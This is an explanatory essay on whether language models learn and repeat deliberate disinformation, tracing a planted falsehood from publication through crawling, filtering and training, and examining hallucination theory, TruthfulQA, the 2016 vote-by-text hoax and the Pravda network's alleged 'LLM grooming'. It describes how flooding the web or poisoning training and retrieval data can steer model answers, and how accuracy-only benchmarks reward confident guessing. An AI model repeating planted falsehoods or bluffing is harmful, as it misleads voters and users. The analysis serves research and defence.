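# Do Language Models Absorb and Repeat Deliberate Disinformation from Their Training Data?

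## What the question asks and how a planted falsehood could reach an answer

In January 2024, a group of election officials and AI researchers asked Meta's language model Llama 2 how to vote by SMS in California. It recommended a supposedly secure service called "Vote by Text", which does not exist (Burke, 2024, *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*). No part of the United States allows voting by text, according to *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* by the test's organisers, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024). Where could the answer have come from?

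Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text, most of it copied from public web pages. Some of those pages contain mistakes, and others contain falsehoods that a government, a political operative or a swindler wrote to mislead people. A model might learn such a falsehood during training and later repeat it to someone who asks an innocent question. It is hard to tell whether, and how often, this happens, because a chatbot can produce the same false sentence in several unrelated ways, and the sentence doesn't show which one was responsible.

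### Lies, mistakes and slanted news

Disinformation is a false claim that someone spreads knowing it is false or intending to mislead. Misinformation is a broader term for any false claim, whatever the intent of the people who spread it. The European Commission, however, uses "misinformation" only for content that people share without harmful intent, so the two terms don't overlap. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europe and Disinformation*, the EU's definition of disinformation also excludes reporting errors, satire, parody and openly partisan news.

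All of these distinctions depend on the author. Suppose three people each post "You can vote by text in California". One wants to keep the other party's supporters at home, another believes it and is trying to help the neighbours, and the third is joking. The words are identical, and a model in training gets only the words. It can learn that the claim is a hoax only if another text, such as a fact-check, describes it as one. Online platforms have more information about who posted a claim, but the European Digital Media Observatory's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024) found the largest ones mostly unwilling to consider intent at all. So before anyone can show that a model repeated disinformation, somebody has to find out who published the claim and why, which can't be determined from the model's output.

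*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "state-coordinated media" for news that a state scripts or curates, and avoids "propaganda" because people also use that word as a political weapon. Such news is related to disinformation, but it can be slanted while every sentence in it is true, so a model that echoes it has not necessarily repeated a falsehood. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "state media" for any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so its collection includes both the editorially independent BBC and Russia's state-controlled RT.

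Data poisoning means placing text in a training corpus (the body of text from which a model learns) to change what the model does. Waight and colleagues think state-coordinated media works on models in a similar way, but without anyone having to target a model. A government that scripts the news for its own citizens may shift a foreign chatbot's answers without ever having thought about chatbots, and so may someone who writes an election hoax to fool voters. Evidence of an intent to deceive people is therefore not evidence of an intent to reach models, or vice versa.

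### Learning a claim and looking it up

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each next piece from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that the pieces which really came next become more probable. In symbols, training makes this sum as small as it can:

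$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ denotes the weights. No term in the sum represents whether the text is true or who wrote it.

Pretraining uses very large amounts of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 2 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of 5.9 trillion, about three quarters of it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a person gives it. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they first train it on examples of good answers and then reward the answers that people or automatic checks rate more highly.

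The training cutoff is the date on which collection of training data stops. For Llama 2's pretraining it was September 2022, so a web page from 2023 can't have influenced that stage. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but describes the model's knowledge as most reliable only up to January 2025. A model is presumably less likely to absorb a claim that first appeared in the last few months before its cutoff.

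Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. In this process, called retrieval, software fetches pages and gives their text to the model along with the question, without changing the model's weights. Retrieval alone can change an answer. When Li and colleagues gave models state media articles about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country had published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English.

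The difference matters when tracing the cause of a false answer. A learned falsehood must have been online before the cutoff, and it stays in the model after the page disappears, until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A retrieved falsehood can be an hour old, and deleting the page can be enough to stop it. Testers who want to measure what is in the weights therefore turn search off, as Anthropic (2026) does when it tests its Claude models on factual questions in 41 subjects. Angwin and colleagues sent their questions through the developer interface, and neither their account nor Burke's mentions a search tool, so "Vote by Text" probably came from Llama 2's weights.

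### Six steps from a published lie to an answer

Suppose somebody did plant the text-voting claim. For it to reach a voter through training, six things have to happen.

1. Someone publishes the claim as readable text. Ettinger and colleagues strip each web page down to its text, so a claim that exists only as lettering inside a picture leaves nothing behind. The place of publication matters too. Touvron and colleagues left out all data from Meta's own products and services, which means that a lie confined to Facebook could not have entered Llama 2's pretraining unless some other site quoted it.

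2. A crawler copies the page. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and reputable publishers seem to do so more often. In the English-language crawls that Li and colleagues examined, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (The figures use the 2025 classification of outlets throughout; the 2022 classification gives 33% and 82%.) They attribute the last jump, from late 2024, to publishers opting out: pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled ones changed much less. All state media together made up only 0.19% of pages by the end, so this was a change in the balance of a small category and no flood.

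3. The filters keep it. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Their rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, of which 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix. None of these rules checks whether a claim is true, and a fluent false article gets through as easily as a fluent true one. Deduplication does blunt the crudest kind of flooding, since a thousand identical copies shrink to one. On the other hand, the developers then repeat pages that score well on a quality classifier, up to seven times.

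4. Training leaves a trace of it in the weights. That models can learn a false claim is not in much doubt. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content, and at a dose of 1,000 the models picked the false answer to a direct question 95.8% to 100% of the time. But the experimenters chose that dose. How often the open web supplies enough repetitions of a particular lie, diluted among billions of other documents, is a separate matter.

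5. Post-training leaves it standing. Developers can train a model to correct a known hoax, to decline, or to send the user to an election office. Angwin and colleagues suspected guardrails of this sort when all five of their models gave accurate answers to a question about the 2020 election having been stolen, the only question of 26 on which that happened. Such training may cover a claim without erasing it. Waight and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training text without damaging the model.

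6. A question draws it out. Here Tian and Rizoiu found a large gap. They also gave their models a game in which a wrong fact would lead to a wrong choice of card, and false training raised the rate of the corresponding wrong choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over matched truthful training. A claim can sit in the weights, ready for a direct question, and have little effect on what the model does otherwise.

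A planted claim must pass every step in the chain to reach an answer, but not every page that carries it has to. If a campaign publishes thousands of pages, crawlers can miss or filters remove nearly all of them and the claim can still get into a corpus. This is one reason to worry about LLM grooming, the practice of flooding the web with propaganda so that models will learn or retrieve it.

When a chatbot searches the web, a false page can reach its answer without having been in its training data. The page only needs to rank well when someone asks, which is easiest in a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that disinformation surfaces this way only when a user asks something very specific about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's guardrails also fail.

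### Other routes to the same false answer

A planted lie is one of at least six explanations for an answer like Llama 2's.

| Explanation | What would have happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted lie | Someone published the claim to mislead, and the model learned it | Pages from an identified campaign in the corpus, and fewer false answers from a model trained without them |
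| Common misconception | Many people wrote it in good faith | The claim appears across the corpus on pages with no tie to a campaign |
| Outdated fact | The claim used to be true | A record of when it was true, and training text from that period |
| Fabrication | The model made up a detail that no source states | No match in the corpus, and details that change from one attempt to the next |
| Accepted false premise | The question took text voting for granted and the model went along | The error disappears when the question is neutral |
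| Retrieved page | The model drew on a false page while answering | A record of the page, and a different answer with search switched off |

These can combine. A lie that enough people believe becomes a common misconception, and most of the copies in a corpus may then come from people who meant no harm. A question such as "How can I vote by SMS in California?" can prompt a model to make up a service, or to recall one from a hoax. A model can still answer correctly despite the false premise. When Angwin and colleagues put the same question to Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, it answered that voting by text is not an option. Outdated facts are usually the easiest to recognise. Nevada has allowed voters to register on election day since 2019, but four of the five models in the test still gave a deadline weeks earlier.

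Angwin and colleagues classed "Vote by Text" as a fabrication. They may well be right, but their label rests on the fact that no such service exists, which would also be true if the model had repeated someone's lie. To investigate further, someone would have to search Llama 2's training corpus, which Touvron and colleagues describe only as a mix of publicly available data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language model security, lists Llama 2 among the models whose developers disclosed no breakdown by source. Anyone can download Llama 2's weights, but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts it, open weights do not mean open data. Olmo 3 is one of the few open-weight models whose training text is also open to search.

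Agreement between models gives a weaker clue. Alyukov and colleagues reason that different chatbots are unlikely to invent the same falsehood independently, so a shared error suggests a shared source. This is persuasive for an odd detail, such as a made-up name or number, but much less so for a plain "yes, you can", which a leading question could draw from several models. Even a shared source could contain an honest mistake rather than deliberate disinformation.

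### Which evidence tests which step

No single kind of study covers the whole chain. Theory about why models err addresses the learning step, predicting which falsehoods a model should repeat consistently and which should appear at random. The record of past campaigns addresses the publication step, which is whether the lie existed as public text before a given cutoff. Comparing chatbots' errors about voting with known false claims works backwards from the answer, and it can show a resemblance but not a cause.

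Controlled training experiments test learning, and sometimes post-training, because the experimenters choose what the model reads and hold the rest fixed. But they skip publication, crawling and filtering. Searches of open corpora show what crawlers and filters let through, and tracing tries to link an answer to particular training documents. Waight and colleagues follow one body of text, Chinese state-coordinated media, from an open corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. They concede that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", and they mostly track slant, which need not be false.

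Tests of deployed chatbots, such as those using claims from the Pravda network of Kremlin-linked websites, examine the last two steps under fairly realistic conditions. But when the chatbot can search the web, a false answer may come from the search results rather than from training. Filtering experiments come closest to a direct test of cause. In these, researchers remove the false text from the corpus, retrain the model, and check whether the false answer goes away.

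## How a repeated falsehood differs from a random error

A model that has learned a false claim from its training text should give much the same false answer each time someone asks, whereas an answer it makes up should vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model could have produced these dates without anyone having published them, but someone who saw only one answer couldn't tell whether the model had made it up or learned it from a false source.

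### Fabrication without any false text

A model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace these errors to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule determines. A model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison, because it can learn how numbers work, but it can't work out where a precinct votes. They proved that a base model will state false arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The proof assumes the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies of statements in ordinary text.

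Later work extended the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give this bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the base model's answers that are false, when people ask questions in the same proportions as in the training text.
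- $N$ is the number of training examples, each a question with an answer.
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$.
- $E_c$ is the set of plausible wrong answers to question $c$, and the minimum picks out the question with the fewest.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take every answer to which the model gives a probability above $1/\min_c|E_c|$, and add up how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in the distribution the training text came from. $\delta$ is the gap between these totals. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

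Polling places make a good example (the numbers here are invented). Suppose a corpus contains a million examples, each stating where one precinct votes in one election. In 300,000 of them the address appears nowhere else, perhaps because only a county notice gave it. The other 700,000 repeat the addresses of better-known places. So $\text{sr}$ is 0.30. Suppose also that every precinct has at least 200 buildings that could plausibly be its polling place but aren't, which makes the second term 2/200, or 0.01. The third term is $(35 + 6\ln 1{,}000{,}000)/1{,}000$, about 0.118. If $\delta$ is 0.02, then

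$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 0.30 - 0.01 - 0.118 - 0.02 \approx 0.15$$

and the base model will send at least 15% of the people who ask to the wrong building. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term shrinks to 0.015 and the floor rises to about 25%. With only 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, the total is negative, and the bound is useless.

The model may well remember those 300,000 addresses. They matter because of an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing: if 30% of a sample consists of items that appeared once, about 30% of future draws will be items that weren't in the sample. For a precinct the model has never seen, nothing in training favours the right building over the 200 wrong ones. The model still names a building because people who discuss polling places in its training text usually name one.

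The bound is uninformative for yes-or-no questions. "Can I vote by text?" has one wrong answer, so $|E_c|$ is 1, the second term is 2, and the total is negative whatever the singleton rate. The theorem can therefore explain made-up addresses, and perhaps made-up names of voting services, but not a false "yes" to this question.

The bound also rests on strong assumptions. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, list those of the 2023 version: each document contains one statement, none is false, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the stock of unseen statements. The crucial assumption for disinformation is that the training text contains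 no falsehoods. This excludes planted lies and honest mistakes, so any remaining errors are fabrications. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues listed "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of error, but they did not treat it formally.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how facts that appear only once in training affect fabrication. They used very simple models, each trained on 10,000 true film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Repeating some of the training examples, sometimes as few as 5%, reduced fabrication by up to 40%. Repetition presumably works the same way for false records. If so, it would make a model invent less but would also entrench any lies in the repeated text.

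Language models can still fabricate facts when the singleton rate is low. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as CVs, catalogues and other people's bibliographies, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may store such facts badly.

### Scoring rules that reward guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar precincts. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Picking one of 201 buildings at random earns about 0.005 points on average, which is more than zero, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

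On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini attempts nearly every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for mistakes in the question itself. If the model should answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and abstaining scores 0. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would average $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ by answering and would do better to abstain. Without such penalties, developers who select models by accuracy will tend to select ones that guess confidently. A confident tone is therefore no evidence that the model learned its answer from any source.

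### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) studies errors that training text makes likely, which it calls imitative falsehoods, and contrasts them with ordinary failures to learn. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 because it was bad at multiplication. A model that learned its training text better should make fewer such errors. GPT-3 also answered that Californians may not marry their first cousins, which is a misconception about the law. A model that predicts human text more accurately might repeat this misconception more often.

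TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried their first set of questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

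Larger models scored lower partly because TruthfulQA counts any answer that avoids a false statement as truthful, even if it is evasive or irrelevant. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", which is true, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion isn't possible, so small models' vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

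Lin and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the models were imitating people rather than failing because of how the questions were worded. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3, although nobody had used it to select the questions. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. They don't dwell on the fact that all of this evidence comes from the models' behaviour, and none of it involves counting how often the false claims appear in training text.

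Critics have found several faults in the benchmark. GPT-3's low score is partly built in because of the selection step. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark of fabrication, notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules for eliminating options could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without using the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier could still pick the correct answer 68.9% of the time without the question, using six surface features, mainly the number of negations. The paper concedes that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. These faults mostly affect multiple-choice scores, and the original results on free-form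 answers don't depend on them.

The finding about size has not held up for newer models. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the post that introduced the benchmark's two-option version, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that even base models seem to improve as they grow. Post-training helps further, and chat models do much better than base models of similar general ability. Larger base models plausibly do better because the web contains many pages debunking famous myths, and they learn those as well. The post also acknowledges that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions like it, while designing post-training. A model is unlikely to get either kind of help with an obscure hoax that nobody has debunked, so a high score is weak evidence that it would resist one.

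### Four marks and how well they work

The two accounts suggest four ways to recognise a repeated falsehood. First, the same false answer should recur across independent samples. If a corpus repeats one false polling address so often that a model gives it with probability 0.8, two samples will both contain that address 64% of the time. If the model's wrong answers are instead spread evenly over 200 buildings, two wrong answers will match only 0.5% of the time. Second, another model trained on the same pages should tend to give the same false address. Third, the error should become more common as the number of copies of the false page rises relative to the true ones. Fourth, the answer may keep some of the source's wording.

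Repetition is the easiest of these to check, as long as the tester samples answers at random. With the common setting that always picks the most probable next token, a model will usually give the same answer every time, even if it is a fabrication. Even with random sampling, fabrications can repeat. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's errors fell from 44% of questions to 14%, and those of Claude Opus 4.5 from 30% to 20%. Between a third and two thirds of the errors therefore survived, and because the questions were obscure, a planted lie is an unlikely explanation for most of them. Repetition also occurs when there are few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. In ten trials,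 DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", though there is only one, and presumably not because a web page had misinformed it.

Agreement between models looks more impressive, and sometimes fabrications do differ as the theory predicts. Asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek gave three unrelated wrong expansions. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models share errors far more often than chance would allow. They compared the answers of over 350 models and looked at the questions that both members of a pair got wrong:

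| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. Two models may agree without having learned the same lie, because they have a common ancestor, because the same wrong option is superficially plausible, or because both are right and the answer key is wrong. These were multiple-choice questions, so the figures don't carry over directly to open answers, where there are many more ways to be wrong. Still, they weaken the argument by Alyukov and colleagues that a falsehood shared by several chatbots probably has a shared source.

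Agreement between models is informative only to the extent that their errors are otherwise independent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) similarly concludes that using a panel of models to choose correct answers works only if their errors are uncorrelated. Letting models confer makes the problem worse, since *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that discussion can lead groups of small models to agree confidently on false claims. Even a shared name can mislead, because "Vote by Text" is about the most obvious name for such a service and two models could easily invent it separately.

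A link between how often a claim appears in the training data and how often a model repeats it would be closer to evidence of cause. In principle, this test separates the two accounts well, because repeating a true fact should reduce fabrication, while repeating a false claim should increase imitation. It requires a searchable corpus or a training experiment. A simple count of pages can mislead because fact-checks repeat a hoax in order to deny it, so a claim could appear on a thousand pages of which nine hundred call it false. Popular subjects also attract more text of every kind. The model's output should depend on how much of the relevant text asserts the claim and how much contradicts it, though post-training can override the effect of both.

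Matching wording between a model's false claim and a training document can be strong evidence that the model repeated the claim, if the match is long and unusual. Researchers have built tools to search for such passages. Short matches are very weak evidence. The simple models that Miao and Kearns trained chose each item in a record by looking only at the item before it, so every adjacent pair in their output came from a true training record. Yet up to about half of the complete records were false, and a search for short fragments of those false records would have found matches in the training data for all of them. The absence of a match is also weak evidence that the model invented a claim, because a model can learn a claim from many differently worded pages and express it in words that none of them used.

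### Why no mark reveals a lie

Even if all four marks were present, they would show only that the model had probably learned the claim from text. They would not reveal the author's motive, just as the three identical posts about voting by text in California did not. If paid operatives wrote the same words as sincere believers, every term in the training loss would be the same. An otherwise identical training run would then produce the same weights, so no test of the resulting model could distinguish the two cases.

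TruthfulQA therefore mixes claims with very different histories. GPT-3 answered that cold weather shows global warming is a hoax, and that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Both answers fit the definition of an imitative falsehood. Whether anyone spread either claim knowing it was false depends on who published it first, what they knew at the time and whether they coordinated with others.

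## Disinformation campaigns and the text they left behind

A criminal trial answered many of these questions for one version of the text-voting claim. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, people posted images on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors charged one of them, Douglass Mackey, and a jury convicted him in 2023. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). The court's opinion traces the hoax from private chats to the texts people sent in response.

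### The vote-by-text hoax of 2016

Mackey posted under the name "Ricky Vaughn" and had 51,000 Twitter followers by September 2016. He belonged to several private message groups whose members worked out how to make pro-Trump posts spread. On 26 September, a member of the group Madman #2 linked to a fake advertisement from that year's Brexit referendum suggesting that people could vote over social media, and asked whether they could make something similar for Clinton. Three weeks later, the group was sharing images that told people to vote by posting "ClintonKaine" and a hashtag on Facebook or Twitter. On 29 October, images about voting by tweet or text appeared in another group, the War Room.

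The next day, members of the War Room worried that Trump supporters would believe the images too and stay home. One posted that the option was only for Clinton voters. Another suggested making the claim more believable by complaining that it was unfair. These exchanges are strong evidence of disinformation, since people sharing an obvious joke have little reason to worry that their own side will believe it. One participant, who testified under the name Microchip, pleaded guilty and said he had hoped Clinton voters would see his posts and vote incorrectly.

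On 1 November Mackey tweeted an image telling Clinton supporters to text "Hillary" to 59925. Shortly after midnight he posted a Spanish version, and later that day he retweeted a third image from another user. He had downloaded the first two from 4chan, a public message board where images with false voting instructions had circulated for months. The court did not identify who made them.

A Twitter user reported the first image within an hour. Twitter initially found no violation of its rules, but it removed the tweets and suspended Mackey's account on 2 November, after several news organisations covered the story. The Clinton campaign already knew about the images on 4chan and had contacted its text-messaging supplier on 29 October. By 2 November the company that controlled the number was sending an automatic reply that the advertisement had nothing to do with the campaign.

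Prosecutors counted about 4,900 phone numbers that texted 59925, according to the Harvard Law Review comment *United States v. Mackey*. The Second Circuit puts the figure at about 5,000 people and says about 98% of them received the automatic warning. At trial the government presented no evidence that Mackey's tweets had tricked anyone into failing to vote properly. The number of texts is weak evidence that they did, because some people may have texted out of curiosity after seeing the news coverage.

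### The prosecution, the defence and the reversal

Prosecutors charged Mackey under a law dating from 1870 that forbids conspiracies to injure people in the exercise of their rights. They argued that he had read the War Room's posts about the hoax and silently joined in, since he usually read the group's messages without commenting and then tweeted on the same theme. They also showed that he expected a close election and thought turnout among minority voters might decide it.

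Mackey testified that he never saw those posts. He said that anyone would know you can't vote from home, and that he had wanted to rile up the media and the Clinton campaign. His lawyers argued that the images were satire. The Harvard Law Review comment, written before the reversal, doubted that such a crude image could fool voters, and criticised the trial because the jury was apparently never asked whether it was satire. An earlier judge in the case had said that the jury would have to acquit if the image was satire. Before convicting Mackey, the jurors told the court several times that they could not agree. The judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

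The appeals court reversed Mackey's conviction because the government had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy. The law punishes only conspiracies, so he could not be guilty under it for acting alone, even if he meant to stop people from voting. The government's evidence depended on 12 messages in a group that received over 600 a day. Mackey had posted nothing there in the two weeks before his tweets, and he had left the other two groups by early October. The court found too little evidence that he had seen any of the 12 messages and ordered an acquittal. It did not decide whether the law covers lies about voting procedure.

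The court accepted that there was evidence of an agreement among War Room members to injure people's right to vote, and that Mackey himself may have had the same aim. It did not find that the images were satire, but it pointed out that other users might have reposted them as satire, or because the images had fooled them and they wanted to spread the word. Prosecutors had 19 witnesses and access to private messages, and still could not prove what Mackey had agreed to. A researcher who finds the same claim on an old web page will usually have much less evidence.

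### The text that survives from the hoax

A crawler could have collected very little of this hoax at its source, because the planning took place in private groups and the false instructions were inside images, which a text-only corpus leaves out. The accompanying text that the court describes was mostly hashtags such as "#ImWithHer", plus one user's thanks to Mackey for "spreading the word". Mackey's tweets were also online for only about a day. Some people probably typed out the claim on 4chan or elsewhere, so a corpus could still contain it as a plain assertion, but the trial record doesn't show how often that happened.

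There is much more text about the hoax, including news reports, legal filings, the Harvard comment and the appeals court's 41-page opinion. Nearly all of it treats the claim as false, as the Second Circuit does in the first paragraph of its opinion. Even Mackey's defenders have to agree that it is false, because the satire defence only works if voting by text is obviously impossible. To explain the case, much of this writing repeats the instruction, sometimes with the number. A model's training data could therefore contain the lie many times, nearly always with a denial nearby, and only training experiments can establish which of the two the model would learn.

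Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022, so it could have included the 2016 news coverage and the 2021 charges, but not the trial or the reversal.

### Other lies about how, when and where to vote

The text-voting images were among several kinds of deceptive voting messages in 2016. Digiday reported that at a Senate hearing with Facebook and Twitter executives, Senator Martin Heinrich raised advertisements that gave the wrong election date, named the wrong polling place or said people could vote by text. The Senate Intelligence Committee also asked Twitter who had created a vote-by-text advertisement, what country they were in, and whether they had targeted any racial or ethnic group. Twitter replied in writing that it generally learned of such tweets from users' reports and then removed them promptly. However, it had at first cleared Mackey's tweet.

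Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts on social media, also tried to keep people from voting. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, analysed its activity for the Senate Intelligence Committee. A summary by the Homeland Security Digital Library lists the agency's methods as malicious misdirection, redirecting support between candidates, and suppressing turnout, and notes that it seemed to single out Black Americans. Of these methods, only misdirection necessarily involves a falsehood. A post arguing that neither candidate deserves a vote can be part of a dishonest campaign yet contain no false claim for a model to learn. Few of the agency's tweets seem to have openly discouraged voting.

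Later campaigns used the telephone. In 2020, two political operatives arranged automated calls warning that police and debt collectors would use the records of people who voted by mail. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a political consultant arranged calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, telling Democrats to save their vote for November. The words of a phone call can enter a text corpus only if someone transcribes them, and the people most likely to do so are journalists and officials exposing the call.

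A false election date or polling place also misleads far fewer people after the election, although a model could still repeat it. The false claim that people can vote by text could still mislead voters in later elections.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, one of the campaigns that leave the most text, is a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material. Its name comes from the Russian word for "truth". VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign information operations, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

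The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) gives the most detailed description of the network. VIGINUM had first found five web domains, all aimed at European countries. A year later there were 182 domains and subdomains. Many redirected to one another, so the project counted 97 distinct sites, aimed at countries from Estonia to South Sudan, at speakers of particular languages, and at NATO and President Macron. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 sites, about 40 of them in Russian and named after regions of Ukraine.

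All of the sites' content is copied. Software takes articles from Russian outlets such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and publishes them, often on several sites at once. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. From the average of 213.4 per site, it estimated that the whole network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. When it announced the report, it gave a more cautious figure of at least 3 million.

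Both figures are rough. The Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The figures also count pages, not false claims. Many pages repeat one another, and because the network copies whole news feeds, it picks up a lot of ordinary news along with the propaganda. Of 100 articles that the US-targeted site published on 30 January 2025, 20 were about the previous day's air accident in Washington.

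Hardly anyone seems to read the sites directly. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its 12 working accounts on X had about 24 followers each, including some of the other accounts. The sites have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and their images overlap. Machine translation leaves errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, because the Russian name is spelled with a K.

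### Evidence that the network targets models

The sites kept producing millions of pages despite having few readers, and the American Sunlight Project concluded that their most likely audience was software, including the crawlers that collect training text. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice. The project compared grooming to search engine optimisation, in which website owners adjust their pages to rank higher in search results, but said grooming differed in its malign intent to make models repeat a particular narrative. It considered grooming related to data poisoning but more covert.

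The argument that the Pravda sites are meant to groom language models rests mainly on their publishing a huge volume of text while neglecting human readers. The project contrasts them with RT, which has a polished website, and with a Russian operation that spent heavily to win an audience through an American media company. Pro-Russian propagandists evidently know how to attract people when they want to. VIGINUM had also found signs that the network's operators were optimising its pages for search engines, so they were giving at least some thought to crawlers.

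None of this shows that language models are the target. Optimising for search engines can also bring in human readers. Cheap automation would produce badly translated pages and broken menus whatever the audience, and an operator whose employer measures output by the number of articles has a reason to publish millions that nobody reads. The American Sunlight Project offers two other explanations, which could be true at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites quote them, or they may want people to see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes claims seem more believable.

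The project's evidence about timing is also weak. It dates the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and treats this as a sign that the operators had chatbots in mind. But elsewhere in the same report it gives the date as early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

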